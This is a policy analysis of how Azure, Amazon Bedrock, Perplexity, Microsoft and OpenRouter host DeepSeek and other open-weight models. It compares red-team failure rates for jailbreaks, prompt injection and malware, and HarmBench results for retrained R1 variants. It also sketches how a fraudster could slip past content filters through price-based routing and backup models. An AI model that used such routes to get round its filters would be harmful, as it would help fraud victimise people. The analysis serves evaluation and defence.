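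Azure offers models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Qwen through Fireworks AI, an American inference company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft Makes 26 Fireworks AI Models Available to Startups on Azure Foundry*. Fireworks runs the models, while Microsoft provides the catalogue, the billing and what the article calls governance.

Some models are in both classes. Microsoft sells DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 directly, and it also announced them as part of the Fireworks range. A customer who buys V3.2 from Microsoft gets a model that Microsoft says it has evaluated, while one who buys it from Fireworks through the same Microsoft catalogue gets a Non-Microsoft Product. The weights may be identical, but the supplier and terms are different, and the filter may be too.

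Microsoft promises default guardrails for the models it sells itself, so a Fireworks AI customer needs to find out separately which filter is running, if any. A buyer could easily miss this difference, because Fireworks's sales material describes its service as "First-party in Microsoft Foundry", with customers' identity checks and billing handled through Microsoft. That wording can suggest that Microsoft vouches for the models.

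Fireworks customers can also import their own fine-tuned versions of popular open models. The customer that fine-tuned a model is the obvious one to test it.

### How well the filter works on DeepSeek-R1

Neither DeepSeek nor CAISI tested R1 behind Azure's filter, and it is hard to find stronger evidence than a test by PointGuard AI, which sells AI security software. PointGuard tested the Azure version of R1 with and without Microsoft's filters, using automated analysis and simulated attacks, and reported how often the model failed in each category.

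| Test | Failed without Azure's filters | Failed with Azure's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| Toxic answers | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Leaks of training data | 32.7% | 10.0% |
| False or made-up answers | 50.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 57.1% | 40% |
| Software supply-chain risk | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Writing malware | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Writing viruses | 93.3% | 93.3% |

PointGuard advises businesses not to use R1 on Azure for anything involving sensitive data or critical decisions, and recommends its own products, so it has an interest in finding that Microsoft's filter isn't enough. It doesn't give the number of prompts, their wording, the filter settings or the date of the test, so nobody could repeat the test from its description. The small rise in supply-chain failures could easily be chance.

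The result for made-up answers is hard to believe, because Azure's standard categories don't include falsehood. Microsoft has an optional check that compares an answer with source documents, but the deployer has to supply the documents, and even a good check probably wouldn't remove every error. Perhaps the filter blocked many of the test prompts and PointGuard counted the blocked requests as passes. If so, this may have improved the other scores too.

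The overall pattern is more credible than the individual rates. The filters helped most with jailbreaks and toxic language, which Azure has classifiers for, and made almost no difference to malware and viruses, which it has no classifiers for. A direct request to R1 for malicious code doesn't have to include toxic language or a jailbreak, so the existing classifiers have little to detect.

This matters to deployers because R1 without risk control was already weak on illegal and criminal requests in DeepSeek's own tests. PointGuard's figures suggest that Azure's filter leaves much of that weakness in place for malicious code, though measuring it would require a test with published prompts and settings.

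### How much responsibility Microsoft has taken over

Microsoft does more than DeepSeek's licence requires. It runs the servers, reviews the models, applies a filter and decides who may turn it off. It also markets the models it sells directly as "secure and managed by Microsoft" with "no third-party dependencies". Microsoft may therefore appear to have replaced DeepSeek as the company responsible for the model.

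Microsoft says that customers using any model in the catalogue remain responsible for obeying the law, reading the model's documentation and choosing a model that suits their purpose. They must also take "appropriate measures", including using Microsoft's filter, to comply with its acceptable use policy and its code of conduct for AI services. Microsoft's evaluation of the DeepSeek models it sells gives customers better information, but their duties are the same as for an unevaluated model from Hugging Face.

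There is a good case for leaving some of this work to the deployer, because only the hotel chain can test the finished chatbot and limit what it can do.

But the hotel chain has to do that work with less information than Microsoft has. Microsoft knows what its red teams found when they tested R1, while the chain gets a warning without figures. If it had the failure rates for fraud or malware, it could judge whether R1 was a sensible choice and which extra checks to buy.

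Microsoft offers a tool for customers to run their own tests. An OpenAI model writes hostile prompts and sends them to the customer's application, and a second one grades the answers. Microsoft says the tool covers hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, jailbreaks, indirect attacks and copied material. These are largely the same risks that the filter covers, so the tool also leaves out fraud and malware. A hotel chain could switch on the default filter, get a good result from the tool and still have a chatbot that writes phishing messages.

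Microsoft warns that the tool works best in English and can't replace manual testing designed for the particular application. A large company may have specialists who can do that testing, but a small hotel chain that chose Azure because it has no such staff probably won't do it. Microsoft doesn't promise to do it for the chain.

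## Amazon Bedrock: recommended filters and shared responsibility

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, also sells businesses access to DeepSeek-R1 through Amazon Bedrock, its service for AI models. AWS offers a filter called Guardrails and urges DeepSeek customers to use it, but leaves the decision to them. Microsoft, by contrast, switches its filter on by default for the models it sells directly.

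### From rented machines to a managed service

R1 reached Bedrock on 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released the weights. At first customers had to set it up themselves. They could choose it from Bedrock Marketplace, a catalogue of models that run on machines the customer rents. In AWS's instructions, reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*, R1 runs on a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Customers who wanted something cheaper could import one of the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

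AWS called R1 "an emerging model" and recommended guardrails from the start, but adding them took some programming. AWSInsider's *Brand-New DeepSeek AI on AWS* reports that R1 in the Marketplace worked with Guardrails only through a separate command, ApplyGuardrail. The hotel chain's software would have had to send each guest's question to the filter, wait for the result before passing the question to R1, and then send R1's answer to the filter before showing it to the guest. The chatbot would still have worked if a developer had left out both checks.

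On 10 March 2025, AWS began to offer R1 as a fully managed model (*DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025). Amazon now ran the machines and customers only had to send requests, but filtering was still optional. AWS "highly recommend[ed]" guardrails in the announcement and used almost the same words in August 2026 on its product page, *DeepSeek in Amazon Bedrock*.

### The Chinese models on Bedrock

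Amazon added DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models in September 2025. On 10 February 2026 it added six more, all Chinese, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). By early November 2026, AWS's *Models at a glance* listed 20 models from five Chinese labs.

| Releasing lab | Models on Bedrock, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V3.1, V3.2 |
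| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B, Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 Next 80B, Qwen3 VL 235B, Qwen3 Coder 480B, Qwen3 Coder 30B, Qwen3 Coder Next |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | M2, M2.1, M2.5 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.7, GLM 4.7 Flash, GLM 5, GLM 5.3 |

The list doesn't include DeepSeek V4 or the popular V4.1-Flash. Customers can still run models outside the managed range on Amazon's machines. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), a technical guide from August, found that Bedrock's import tool accepted none of the five labs' flagship models, because it supports only a fixed set of model designs. But all five could run on servers that the customer rented and set up, including through SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building and running AI models.

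A company that insists on the newest DeepSeek model is therefore in roughly the same position as R1's first customers. It can send text to Guardrails as a separate service, but it has to build that step itself.

### How a customer builds a guardrail

A guardrail is a set of filters that the customer chooses. In AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*, the customer opens the Guardrails menu in the Bedrock console, creates a guardrail and configures as many filters as it needs:

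- Content filters block harmful material. Campus Technology's *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails* (2025) quotes AWS's examples, which include offensive language and explicit content.
- Denied topics are subjects that the customer doesn't want the model to discuss.
- Word filters look for particular words in the text.
- Sensitive-information filters find personal data and can remove it.
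- Two further checks, contextual grounding and Automated Reasoning, are meant to catch made-up answers.

The customer also writes the message that users see when the guardrail blocks something, and can then test the guardrail on sample inputs and adjust the filters.

AWS's example is a word filter that shows the user the blocked message if a prompt contains "politics". This is crude, because it would presumably stop a hotel guest who asks the chatbot for directions to the university's politics department but not one who asks which party to vote for.

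Denied topics are more useful against the fraudster who wants a fake payment reminder. The hotel chain could make requests for guests' card details a denied topic, which would cover a risk that Azure's default categories miss. But the chain has to anticipate this risk. If its chatbot also helps guests with real payments, the chain has to define the topic narrowly enough that those aren't blocked too.

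AWS's launch posts for R1 and its DeepSeek product page give no figures for how many harmful requests a guardrail stops or how many harmless ones it blocks. The PointGuard and CAISI results don't provide these figures either, because neither set covers Guardrails.

Customers can measure some of this themselves. Bedrock's evaluation tools automatically score a model on measures such as accuracy, robustness and toxicity, and customers can have people judge qualities such as style and brand voice. The hotel chain wouldn't learn much about fraud from a low toxicity score, because a phishing message can be polite. But it can supply its own test questions, so it could write a few hundred requests for help with fraud and compare the model's responses with and without the guardrail.

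### A request without a guardrail

If a customer never creates a guardrail, its requests probably go straight to the model. AWS's instructions for developers suggest this. AWS's *DeepSeek V3.2* takes a new customer through five steps, from opening an account to sending a first question. The sample requests contain the model's name and the question, and some set a maximum length for the answer, but none mentions a guardrail. AWS's page on R1, *DeepSeek-R1*, has the same five steps.

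This isn't proof, since Amazon could run a filter in the background, but AWS would then have little reason to keep urging DeepSeek customers to add one.

Without a guardrail, the customer has to rely on the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the weights and on whatever Amazon's abuse detection catches. If Amazon runs R1 as DeepSeek published it, those refusals are weak, as DeepSeek's own tests showed.

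AWS also warns customers less than Microsoft does. Its R1 page has nothing like Microsoft's warning about R1-0528, and it links to DeepSeek's launch notice for more about the model's development and performance. For Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's own models, AWS advises customers in a "Service Card" to test the service on their own content for each use.

There is a reasonable case for making the filter optional, since one default can't suit every customer, but Microsoft has the same range of customers and gives them a filter by default. Those who need something different, such as a crime novelist writing a convincing villain, can adjust it. The difference matters most for a small business that never changes the safety settings, because it gets a filter on Azure and probably none on Bedrock.

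### What Amazon scans and what it keeps

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon itself may also use automated tools to detect activity on Bedrock that violates its terms or those of the model's developer. The document doesn't explain which kinds of text would trigger these tools.

Bedrock's general rule is "zero operator access", meaning Amazon's staff don't see customers' prompts and answers. AWS lists a few exceptions where it may store or review content, and two of them concern particular closed models. If a classifier flags traffic to OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and Amazon's staff may review what the classifier flags. Some customers are exempt from the Claude rule until the end of 2026.

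AWS names no Chinese model in these rules and expressly excludes OpenAI's four open-weight models, without giving a reason. Part of the reason may be that Claude Fable 5 is much more capable than R1, so its misuse could do more damage. It may also matter that Anthropic and OpenAI can negotiate conditions for the sale of their models, while DeepSeek gave up that power when it published R1 under the MIT licence.

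The other exception is child sexual abuse material. Bedrock scans images that customers submit or generate, and may block a request if it finds apparent abuse. Amazon may then store and review the flagged material, but only to determine whether it is abuse material, and may report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority. The scan applies to Kimi K2.5, which accepts images, but not to R1 or DeepSeek V3.2, which accept and produce only text.

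A text conversation with a DeepSeek model therefore seems to fall outside every case in which AWS says it stores or reviews content. Many customers will see that as an advantage. The hotel chain's guests, for example, may type in passport numbers or complaints about their health. But it makes slow abuse harder to find. If the fraudster asks for one payment reminder a day for three months, each request looks ordinary, and AWS keeps no record of the text that it could search for a pattern. The chain can keep its own records, and AWS recommends that customers log activity on their accounts.

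If Amazon's tools find a likely violation, AWS may email the customer to ask how it uses Bedrock. AWS can suspend access to one model or to the whole service if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't reply. The email goes to the address on the account, so a hotel chain whose account still lists a former employee's address could lose its chatbot without seeing the email.

AWS doesn't share the content it keeps with the companies that developed the models, including DeepSeek. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team copies each developer's model into an account that Amazon owns and the developer can't enter, so the developer can't see the logs, prompts or answers.

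This should reassure customers worried about sending their data to China. It also means that if guests find a new way to make DeepSeek V3.2 write phishing messages, DeepSeek won't learn about it by watching Bedrock traffic. The hotel chain could report the problem to DeepSeek, but no agreement between them requires either to act.

### Whose terms apply

Amazon sells the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models in Bedrock's managed range, but AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* classes them as "Third-Party Content". The additional terms it lists for them are the labs' own licences, while other developers' models come with more terms.

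| Models on Bedrock | Seller | Developer's terms | Content kept under the model-specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Commercial terms and a usage policy | All traffic, for up to 30 days |
| Mistral's models | AWS | Terms that include limited cover against intellectual-property claims | None listed |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss models | AWS | A licence and a usage policy | None listed |
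| DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | AWS | The lab's licence | None listed |

Under its terms, Anthropic can ask customers for information to verify who they are and how they use the service, and it can suspend those that break the usage policy. It also promises to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims. Mistral is less involved, but Amazon may tell it which customers use its models and how much, without sharing what they write.

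In its model card for V3.2, DeepSeek applies its platform terms to customers of its own API and puts the published weights under the MIT licence. The platform terms therefore don't cover use of the model on Bedrock.

Amazon's rules for its customers fill some of this gap. Its Responsible AI Policy, last updated in January 2025, covers third-party models as well as Amazon's own (AWS, 2025). Among other things, it forbids intentional deception, unlawful tracking and unauthorised impersonation, and customers may not "facilitate or allow others" to do these things either. The fraudster's phishing message is plainly deceptive, and the hotel chain could be in breach if it knew about the fraud and did nothing.

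DeepSeek customers on Bedrock thus accept restrictions on how they use the model that the MIT licence doesn't contain. These terms don't commit Amazon to testing R1 or keeping its failure rate below any level. Amazon's general customer agreement does little to change this, since AWS treats the use of Third-Party Content as the customer's choice.

Moonshot may be more closely involved with its Kimi models on Bedrock. AWS's *Kimi K2.5* says that access through Bedrock counts as access through "Certified Inference Partners" under the model's terms. It doesn't explain what certification requires, which could include safety checks or be only a commercial arrangement. Kimi K3's licence obliges large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot, so Amazon presumably reached an agreement before it added the model in autumn 2026.

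The hotel chain could also rent DeepSeek V3.2 from Google. According to Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the model has been generally available as a managed service since 10 December 2025, two months before Amazon added it, and Google processes requests in the United States. The MIT licence lets Google, like Amazon, choose its own filters and terms, so the chain would have to check Google's separately even though the model is the same.

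### How well shared responsibility fits harmful answers

Under AWS's standard shared responsibility model, Amazon protects the infrastructure that runs its cloud, while customers control the content they put there and configure the services they use. AWS applies this division to data protection in Bedrock. It covers who secures the servers and who manages the passwords, but not who is responsible for a phishing message written by a model.

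AWS states separately, in one sentence of its abuse-detection rules, that customers are responsible for what they and their end users put into Bedrock and for the content they generate with it. In effect, this extends the customer's side of shared responsibility to include the model's answers.

The division works well for ordinary cloud storage. If the hotel chain keeps its booking records on AWS, Amazon protects the building and the hardware, and the chain decides who can open the files. If the chain accidentally made them public, it could have checked the setting and corrected it. Much of the safety work on a chatbot is similar. The chain can protect its access keys and decide whether the chatbot may send emails or look up bookings.

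The chain can keep a file private by choosing the right storage setting, but it can do everything right and still get a harmful answer, because any filter will miss some harmful requests and R1 often fails to refuse them. The chain didn't train R1 or put it in Bedrock's catalogue, and only Amazon can withdraw the model for every customer or give them all a default filter. The contract still makes the chain responsible for harmful answers, which it can reduce but not eliminate.

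Amazon can fairly reply that it doesn't know what each customer is building, so it can't judge whether a given answer is appropriate. Advice about drug doses, for example, might be right in a hospital's application but reckless in a hotel's. Customers also pay for a service in which Amazon's staff don't read their conversations.

That reply is convincing for answers that depend on context, but much less so for requests that almost no legitimate customer needs a model to fulfil, such as step-by-step help with a chemical attack. Amazon could block those requests for all customers with an automated filter, without its staff reading anything. It already does this for images of child sexual abuse, which Bedrock scans for even if the customer hasn't created a guardrail.

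## Perplexity and Microsoft: hosts that retrained DeepSeek-R1

A host can also change the model itself. In early 2025 Microsoft and Perplexity, an American AI search company, each trained DeepSeek-R1 further and published the result under a new name. Every copy of the new weights includes the effects of this additional training, known as post-training, along with any new faults it introduced.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

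Perplexity released R1 1776 on 19 February 2025, a month after DeepSeek published R1. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. R1 tended to avoid topics that China censors, or to answer with the Communist Party's line, and Perplexity wanted a model that would discuss them freely.

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a classifier to recognise them in several languages. Perplexity used the classifier to collect 40,000 user prompts, then trained R1 on those prompts and suitable answers to produce R1 1776. It said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts, but it hasn't disclosed where they came from. When R1 1776 answers a question about Taiwan, its reply is therefore shaped by texts that Perplexity chose and outsiders can't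 inspect.

Perplexity reports two kinds of test on its *R1 1776* model page. In the first, human annotators and AI judges used more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects to measure how often the model dodged a question or gave a sanitised answer. The second compared its maths and reasoning with the original R1's and found them about equal.

Perplexity reports no test there of whether R1 1776 had become more likely to write malware or phishing messages. It may have run one without publishing it. It had a particular reason to check, because it had just trained R1 to answer questions the model used to avoid, and such training can also make a model more likely to comply with requests it should refuse.

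Perplexity sold access to R1 1776 through its own service and also gave the weights away. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the weights carry the MIT licence, so Perplexity disclaims liability just as DeepSeek did with R1. Perplexity's model page doesn't advise hosts to add a filter, though DeepSeek later gave that advice in its paper.

### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025, on Azure and as a free download. Like Perplexity, Microsoft wanted the model to answer questions on topics that R1 blocked, but it also wanted fewer harmful answers.

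In announcing the model for Microsoft, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues say they collected keywords on the blocked topics, turned each into several questions and translated the questions into other languages. DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's internal models then generated answers and the reasoning behind them, which produced about 350,000 training examples. To teach the model what to refuse, the team added 110,000 safety examples from Tülu 3, a public training dataset, or roughly a quarter of the total.

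To test the first aim, Microsoft gave the models 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3 percent of them, R1 1776 to 99.1 percent and the original R1 to 30.7 percent. (Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* says in its written summary that the model "blocked" 99.3 percent, the opposite of what the company found.) One of Microsoft's own AI models also graded how well each answer addressed the question, from 0 to 4. The average grade was 3.62 for MAI-DS-R1, 2.76 for R1 1776 and 1.68 for the original R1.

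Microsoft tested its own product here, and neither score measures whether the answers are true. A fluent, relevant and false account of Chinese history could score well on both. Perplexity's test measured evasion, so it doesn't show whether the answers are true either.

### What the retraining did to harmful answers

Hassan and colleagues also tested whether the retraining had made the model more dangerous, and Perplexity's page reports no such test. They gave all three models 320 prompts from HarmBench, the public test on which R1 did worst in DeepSeek's own report. A publicly available classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

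| Share of harmful answers | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 320 prompts | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Copyright | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| Misinformation | 50.0% | 64.8% | 31.5% |
| Cybercrime | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Chemical and biological threats | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Illegal activities | 18.9% | 17.0% | 1.9% |

Microsoft also had an interest in a good result. But DeepSeek's own HarmBench score for R1 with the reasoning hidden implies that about 42 percent of its answers were harmful, which is close to Microsoft's figure. This supports Microsoft's score for the original R1, but not its score for MAI-DS-R1.

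The table doesn't prove that Perplexity made R1 more dangerous. The overall rates work out to 154 harmful answers for R1 1776 and 141 for R1, a gap small enough to be chance. Microsoft also recorded 20 "parse errors" for R1 1776, presumably answers that its software couldn't read, and doesn't explain how it counted them. The rise in misinformation is larger and deserves a follow-up. Perplexity's training also seems to have made the model's visible reasoning somewhat less harmful. The share of harmful text there fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, although Microsoft recorded 67 parse errors in that part of the test.

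The improvement in MAI-DS-R1 is much too large to be due to chance, but over half of it comes from prompts about copyrighted material. The rates imply that 80 of the 320 prompts asked for protected text such as song lyrics. R1 complied with 60 of those and MAI-DS-R1 with 21. Excluding these prompts, the share of harmful answers falls from about 34 percent for R1 to 19 percent for MAI-DS-R1. That is still a substantial improvement, but smaller than the cut of more than half that Microsoft advertises.

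The gains also vary a great deal between crimes. Microsoft's published examples include a request for a romance-scam script, in which a criminal pretends to love a victim to get money. R1 and R1 1776 both wrote the script and described it as educational, and R1 1776 included answers to the victim's doubts and a second demand for money. MAI-DS-R1 refused and explained how to recognise such scams. The fraudster who wants a phishing message from the hotel chatbot would probably also get less help if it ran on MAI-DS-R1, although this inference rests on an example Microsoft chose.

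Among these categories, the retrained MAI-DS-R1 did worst on cybercrime, where it still gave harmful answers to more than a third of the prompts. Azure's default filter has no category for malware, so it may not block these answers.

The HarmBench results also cover only the prompts as written. Neither the announcement nor the model page reports a separate jailbreak test, although DeepSeek's study had shown how vulnerable R1 was to jailbreaks. The safety examples included jailbreak attempts, which may have helped, but Microsoft warns that the model may still be vulnerable.

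### What Brad Smith told the Senate

When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, Senator Jacky Rosen asked him how the United States should treat AI models from adversarial countries. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Smith distinguished DeepSeek's app from its model. He said Microsoft bans its employees from using the app and keeps it out of its app store because of data going to China and content associated with Chinese propaganda. But because the model was open source, he said, Microsoft could analyse it and "change the code in the model" to remove "the harmful side effects".

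Smith didn't say which model Microsoft had changed, and people who reported on the hearing interpreted him differently. In *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*, Shibu (2025) notes that Azure had offered DeepSeek's model since January, and soon afterwards writes that Microsoft downloaded the model and changed it, so a reader could easily conclude that Azure's customers were getting the changed version. Tiber Creek Group (2025), a Washington lobbying firm, reports Smith as saying, more generally, that an open-source model allows developers to remove harmful side effects.

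The transcript supports the view that Microsoft had changed a model, and that model was almost certainly MAI-DS-R1. Microsoft had released it the month before the hearing, with the aims Smith described. The company gave it a separate name and catalogue entry, and compared it with the ordinary R1 in tests. After the hearing, Microsoft began selling DeepSeek's revised R1-0528 with a warning that R1 was less aligned than other models. That warning would be odd if Microsoft had already repaired the R1 it was selling.

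This isn't proof, because Microsoft never disclosed whether it altered the ordinary R1 after its own tests in January. But Smith's answer doesn't show that it did, and a customer who chose "DeepSeek-R1" from Azure's catalogue shouldn't assume that the model had received the retraining.

Smith also claimed more than Microsoft's results support. MAI-DS-R1 still gave harmful answers to a fifth of the HarmBench prompts, so the retraining reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them. Microsoft writes on its page for the model that "previous limitations and considerations for the model remain", including security considerations. Microsoft kept data from going to China by running the model on its own servers, which did not require changing the model's weights.

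### What is still DeepSeek's doing

Retraining a model makes it harder to say whose it is. One way to divide the credit and blame is to run the same tests on the original and retrained weights, then attribute any differences to whoever did the retraining and the rest to DeepSeek.

Some of the models' behaviours can be clearly attributed to the company that trained them. DeepSeek-R1 and the versions retrained by Perplexity and Microsoft all solved 73.3 percent of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, so DeepSeek deserves the credit for that skill. Perplexity and Microsoft are responsible for their versions' readiness to discuss Chinese politics. If Perplexity's R1 1776 invents a massacre or denies a real one, Perplexity can't blame DeepSeek's censorship of the topic.

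Retraining also has unplanned effects. In Microsoft's tests, R1 1776 solved 79.6 percent of a set of maths problems in Chinese, compared with 88.0 percent for R1, although Perplexity says on its page that the model's maths had not suffered. MAI-DS-R1 scored 54 percent on one code-completion test, compared with 26 percent for R1, even though Microsoft lists no training examples aimed at code. The retrainer should answer for such side effects, good or bad, because only the retrainer could have looked for them before release.

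DeepSeek-R1 generated some of the answers that Microsoft used to correct it, so a slanted phrase in MAI-DS-R1's output could have come from DeepSeek and survived the correction. Microsoft concedes that its model may retain biases from the original. But DeepSeek had no say in which questions Microsoft asked or which answers it kept, so it is fair to hold Microsoft responsible for the choice of material.

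Responsibility is hardest to assign for faults that the retrainer inherited and did not fix. R1 and R1 1776 gave harmful answers to almost the same share of the cybercrime prompts, so that weakness evidently began with DeepSeek. But Perplexity decided to publish the model with the weakness still in it and to sell access. A company can be responsible for releasing a faulty product even if it did not cause the fault. Microsoft's position on malware is harder to defend than Perplexity's in one respect, because Microsoft had measured the remaining weakness.

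Perplexity could reply that it had less information, since it released R1 1776 before DeepSeek had finished its safety report and couldn't have known the failure rates in it. But this also meant that Perplexity had no published figures from DeepSeek to use in place of its own tests.

A serious objection to holding retrainers responsible for so much is that it could discourage retraining. Amazon urges customers to add a filter to R1 but has announced no retraining of it, while Microsoft retrained one version and halved its harmful answers. If retraining makes a company responsible for everything the model does, while a host that leaves the weights unchanged is responsible for nothing, the sensible business decision is not to retrain, and customers get a worse model.

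Every host should be held responsible for its decision to offer a model, whether or not it has changed the weights. A host that retrains a model should also test what its changes did and make sure its claims about them are true. By that standard, Microsoft did considerably better than Perplexity, though Smith's statement to the Senate fell short. The law may divide responsibility differently, since European law has its own test for when someone who modifies a model takes on the original developer's obligations.

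### Other hosts of the retrained weights

Both retrained models are open-weight, so Perplexity and Microsoft have no more control over other people's copies than DeepSeek has over copies of R1.

R1 1776 spread fairly widely. Hugging Face recorded 57,030 downloads in one month and 25 derived models, including 12 compressed copies that need less memory to run. The model's page there also had a chat box that used outside inference companies, so at least one was apparently serving the model. Perplexity's tests of its own release don't cover the derived models, and both compression and further training can change how a model behaves.

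Suppose an inference company rents a compressed copy of R1 1776 to the hotel chain, and a guest loses money to a phishing message that the chatbot wrote. DeepSeek trained the original model, Perplexity retrained it, and a volunteer may have compressed it. DeepSeek and Perplexity have disclaimed liability in their licences. Of the four, only the inference company has a contract with the chain, and only it could have put a filter around this copy or taken it offline. It should therefore test the exact copy it rents out rather than rely on DeepSeek's results for R1 or Perplexity's for R1 1776.

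A host that downloads MAI-DS-R1 gets the extra refusals Microsoft trained into it but does not get the filter Azure applies by default. Microsoft tells developers on the model's Hugging Face page to add content filtering and continuous monitoring, and recommends human review or automated checks for sensitive uses. As with DeepSeek's advice on risk control, a host can ignore this advice without breaking the MIT licence. Microsoft did publish harm figures, so a host can see roughly what it needs to guard against.

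### Whether the models are still on sale

OpenRouter's *R1 1776* (2025) page was still up in November 2026, but it listed no price or host, so OpenRouter had probably stopped selling the model. It still offered another Perplexity product, Sonar Reasoning Pro, which it described as "powered by DeepSeek R1". That could mean DeepSeek's own weights, R1 1776 or some later version, and the description may be out of date. Customers can't tell from it which company's safety tests apply, if any do.

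MAI-DS-R1 seems to have attracted much less interest. In October 2025 Hugging Face showed 284 downloads for the month and listed no inference company offering it. Microsoft still listed the model in Azure's catalogue in March 2026, under the MIT licence and with the default filter.

Microsoft later added a link to a training-data summary to the Hugging Face page, apparently after October 2025, and gave no reason in the edit record. It may have done so because European law requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market to publish such a summary. In that case, Microsoft may have considered itself responsible for at least part of what a developer must disclose. But it could also have published the summary as a precaution, or because it does so for every model it releases.

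Microsoft has since gone back to retraining DeepSeek's models, this time for its own product. Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company was considering a fine-tuned DeepSeek V4, or another open model, for Copilot Cowork, an AI tool that carries out office tasks. Businesses were running up large bills with the tool's Anthropic and OpenAI models, and DeepSeek would be cheaper. Microsoft told Axios that it had added safeguards and made changes to reduce bias, that customers could choose whether to use the model, and that their data would stay within its cloud. The company had not made a final choice.

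If Microsoft chose DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork, it would retrain the model, run it and build the product around it, so it could hardly tell customers to design the application's safeguards themselves, as it does on Azure. It would also need evidence that the MAI-DS-R1 tests don't provide, especially on agent hijacking, where R1-0528 did badly in CAISI's tests. Reducing political bias wouldn't fix that weakness, and Microsoft gave no test results for the safeguards it described to Axios.

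## Inference companies and routers: one model, many hosts

Microsoft and Perplexity gave their retrained versions of R1 new names, so customers could at least tell them apart from DeepSeek's original. But inference companies such as Together AI, Fireworks AI, DeepInfra and Groq may all sell the same DeepSeek or Qwen model under the same name. Each company decides how to run the model, what to filter and what to record.

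A router puts one more company between the customer and the model. The hotel chain could open one account with OpenRouter, name the model it wants and let OpenRouter pick a host for each guest's question. OpenRouter has more than 60 hosts, according to its routing guide. If the chain keeps the default settings, it relies on the safety practices of companies it didn't choose.

### How OpenRouter chooses a host

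By default, OpenRouter moves any host with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue. It then picks one of the cheapest remaining hosts, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. The others serve as backups if the first choice returns a server error or is too busy.

The guide gives an example with three hosts that charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so if all three are working, the $1 host gets about 73 percent of requests, the $2 host 18 percent and the $3 host 8 percent. If the $2 host has just had an outage, the $1 host gets 90 percent and the $3 host 10 percent.

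When hosts charge the same price, the choice between them is nearly random. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven hosts already selling it on OpenRouter that day, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Choosing by price would give most of the seven an equal chance of receiving any given question.

The default routing rule does not factor in safety, so a host that raises its price by 10 percent to pay for a filter becomes about 17 percent less likely to get a request than an otherwise identical rival without one. A small classifier such as Qwen3Guard may require a much smaller increase, but a host competing on price still has a reason to leave it out.

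If a request lets the model use tools, for example to look up a booking, OpenRouter ranks hosts by how well they handle such requests and puts the worst performers last. The guide describes no similar ranking for refusals or filters.

Customers can override the default by listing the hosts they accept, excluding particular hosts, or requiring hosts that keep no data. No setting in the guide selects hosts with a content filter, so the hotel chain would have to find out which hosts have one and list them by name.

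### One fraudster and two hosts

Suppose the hotel chain uses a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, and the $1 and $3 hosts from the example are both working. The $1 host has no filter and keeps no text. The $3 host blocks requests it recognises as fraud and keeps text for a month to look for abuse. Both hosts are invented, but a customer using the default settings could be routed to either kind.

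A fraudster posing as a guest asks the chatbot for a fake payment reminder. Nine times out of ten, his request goes to the cheap host, where the model's own refusals are the only safeguard. If he sends ten requests and OpenRouter chooses afresh each time, there is about a 35 percent chance that the stricter host receives none of them. If it does receive one and blocks it, he can try again, and the host has only one odd request on record instead of a series.

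OpenRouter lets customers list backup models, and several events, including a moderation flag, make it switch to the next model on the list. A flagged request for a phishing message could therefore go to a second model automatically, with no charge for the failed attempt. This helps a crime novelist whose scene a filter has blocked by mistake, but it weakens the filter as a defence against fraud.

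The guide lists server errors and rate limits, but not moderation flags, as reasons to try another host of the same model. So if a host correctly reports that it blocked a request, the request should stop there unless the chain includes a backup model.

The chain can avoid most of these problems by choosing one host whose rules it has read and turning off the backups. It then loses some of the router's reliability, because its chatbot will stop working whenever that host does. The chain may also need to specify which variant of the model it wants, because some hosts offer more than one. The guide explains how to select one, such as DeepInfra's "turbo" version.

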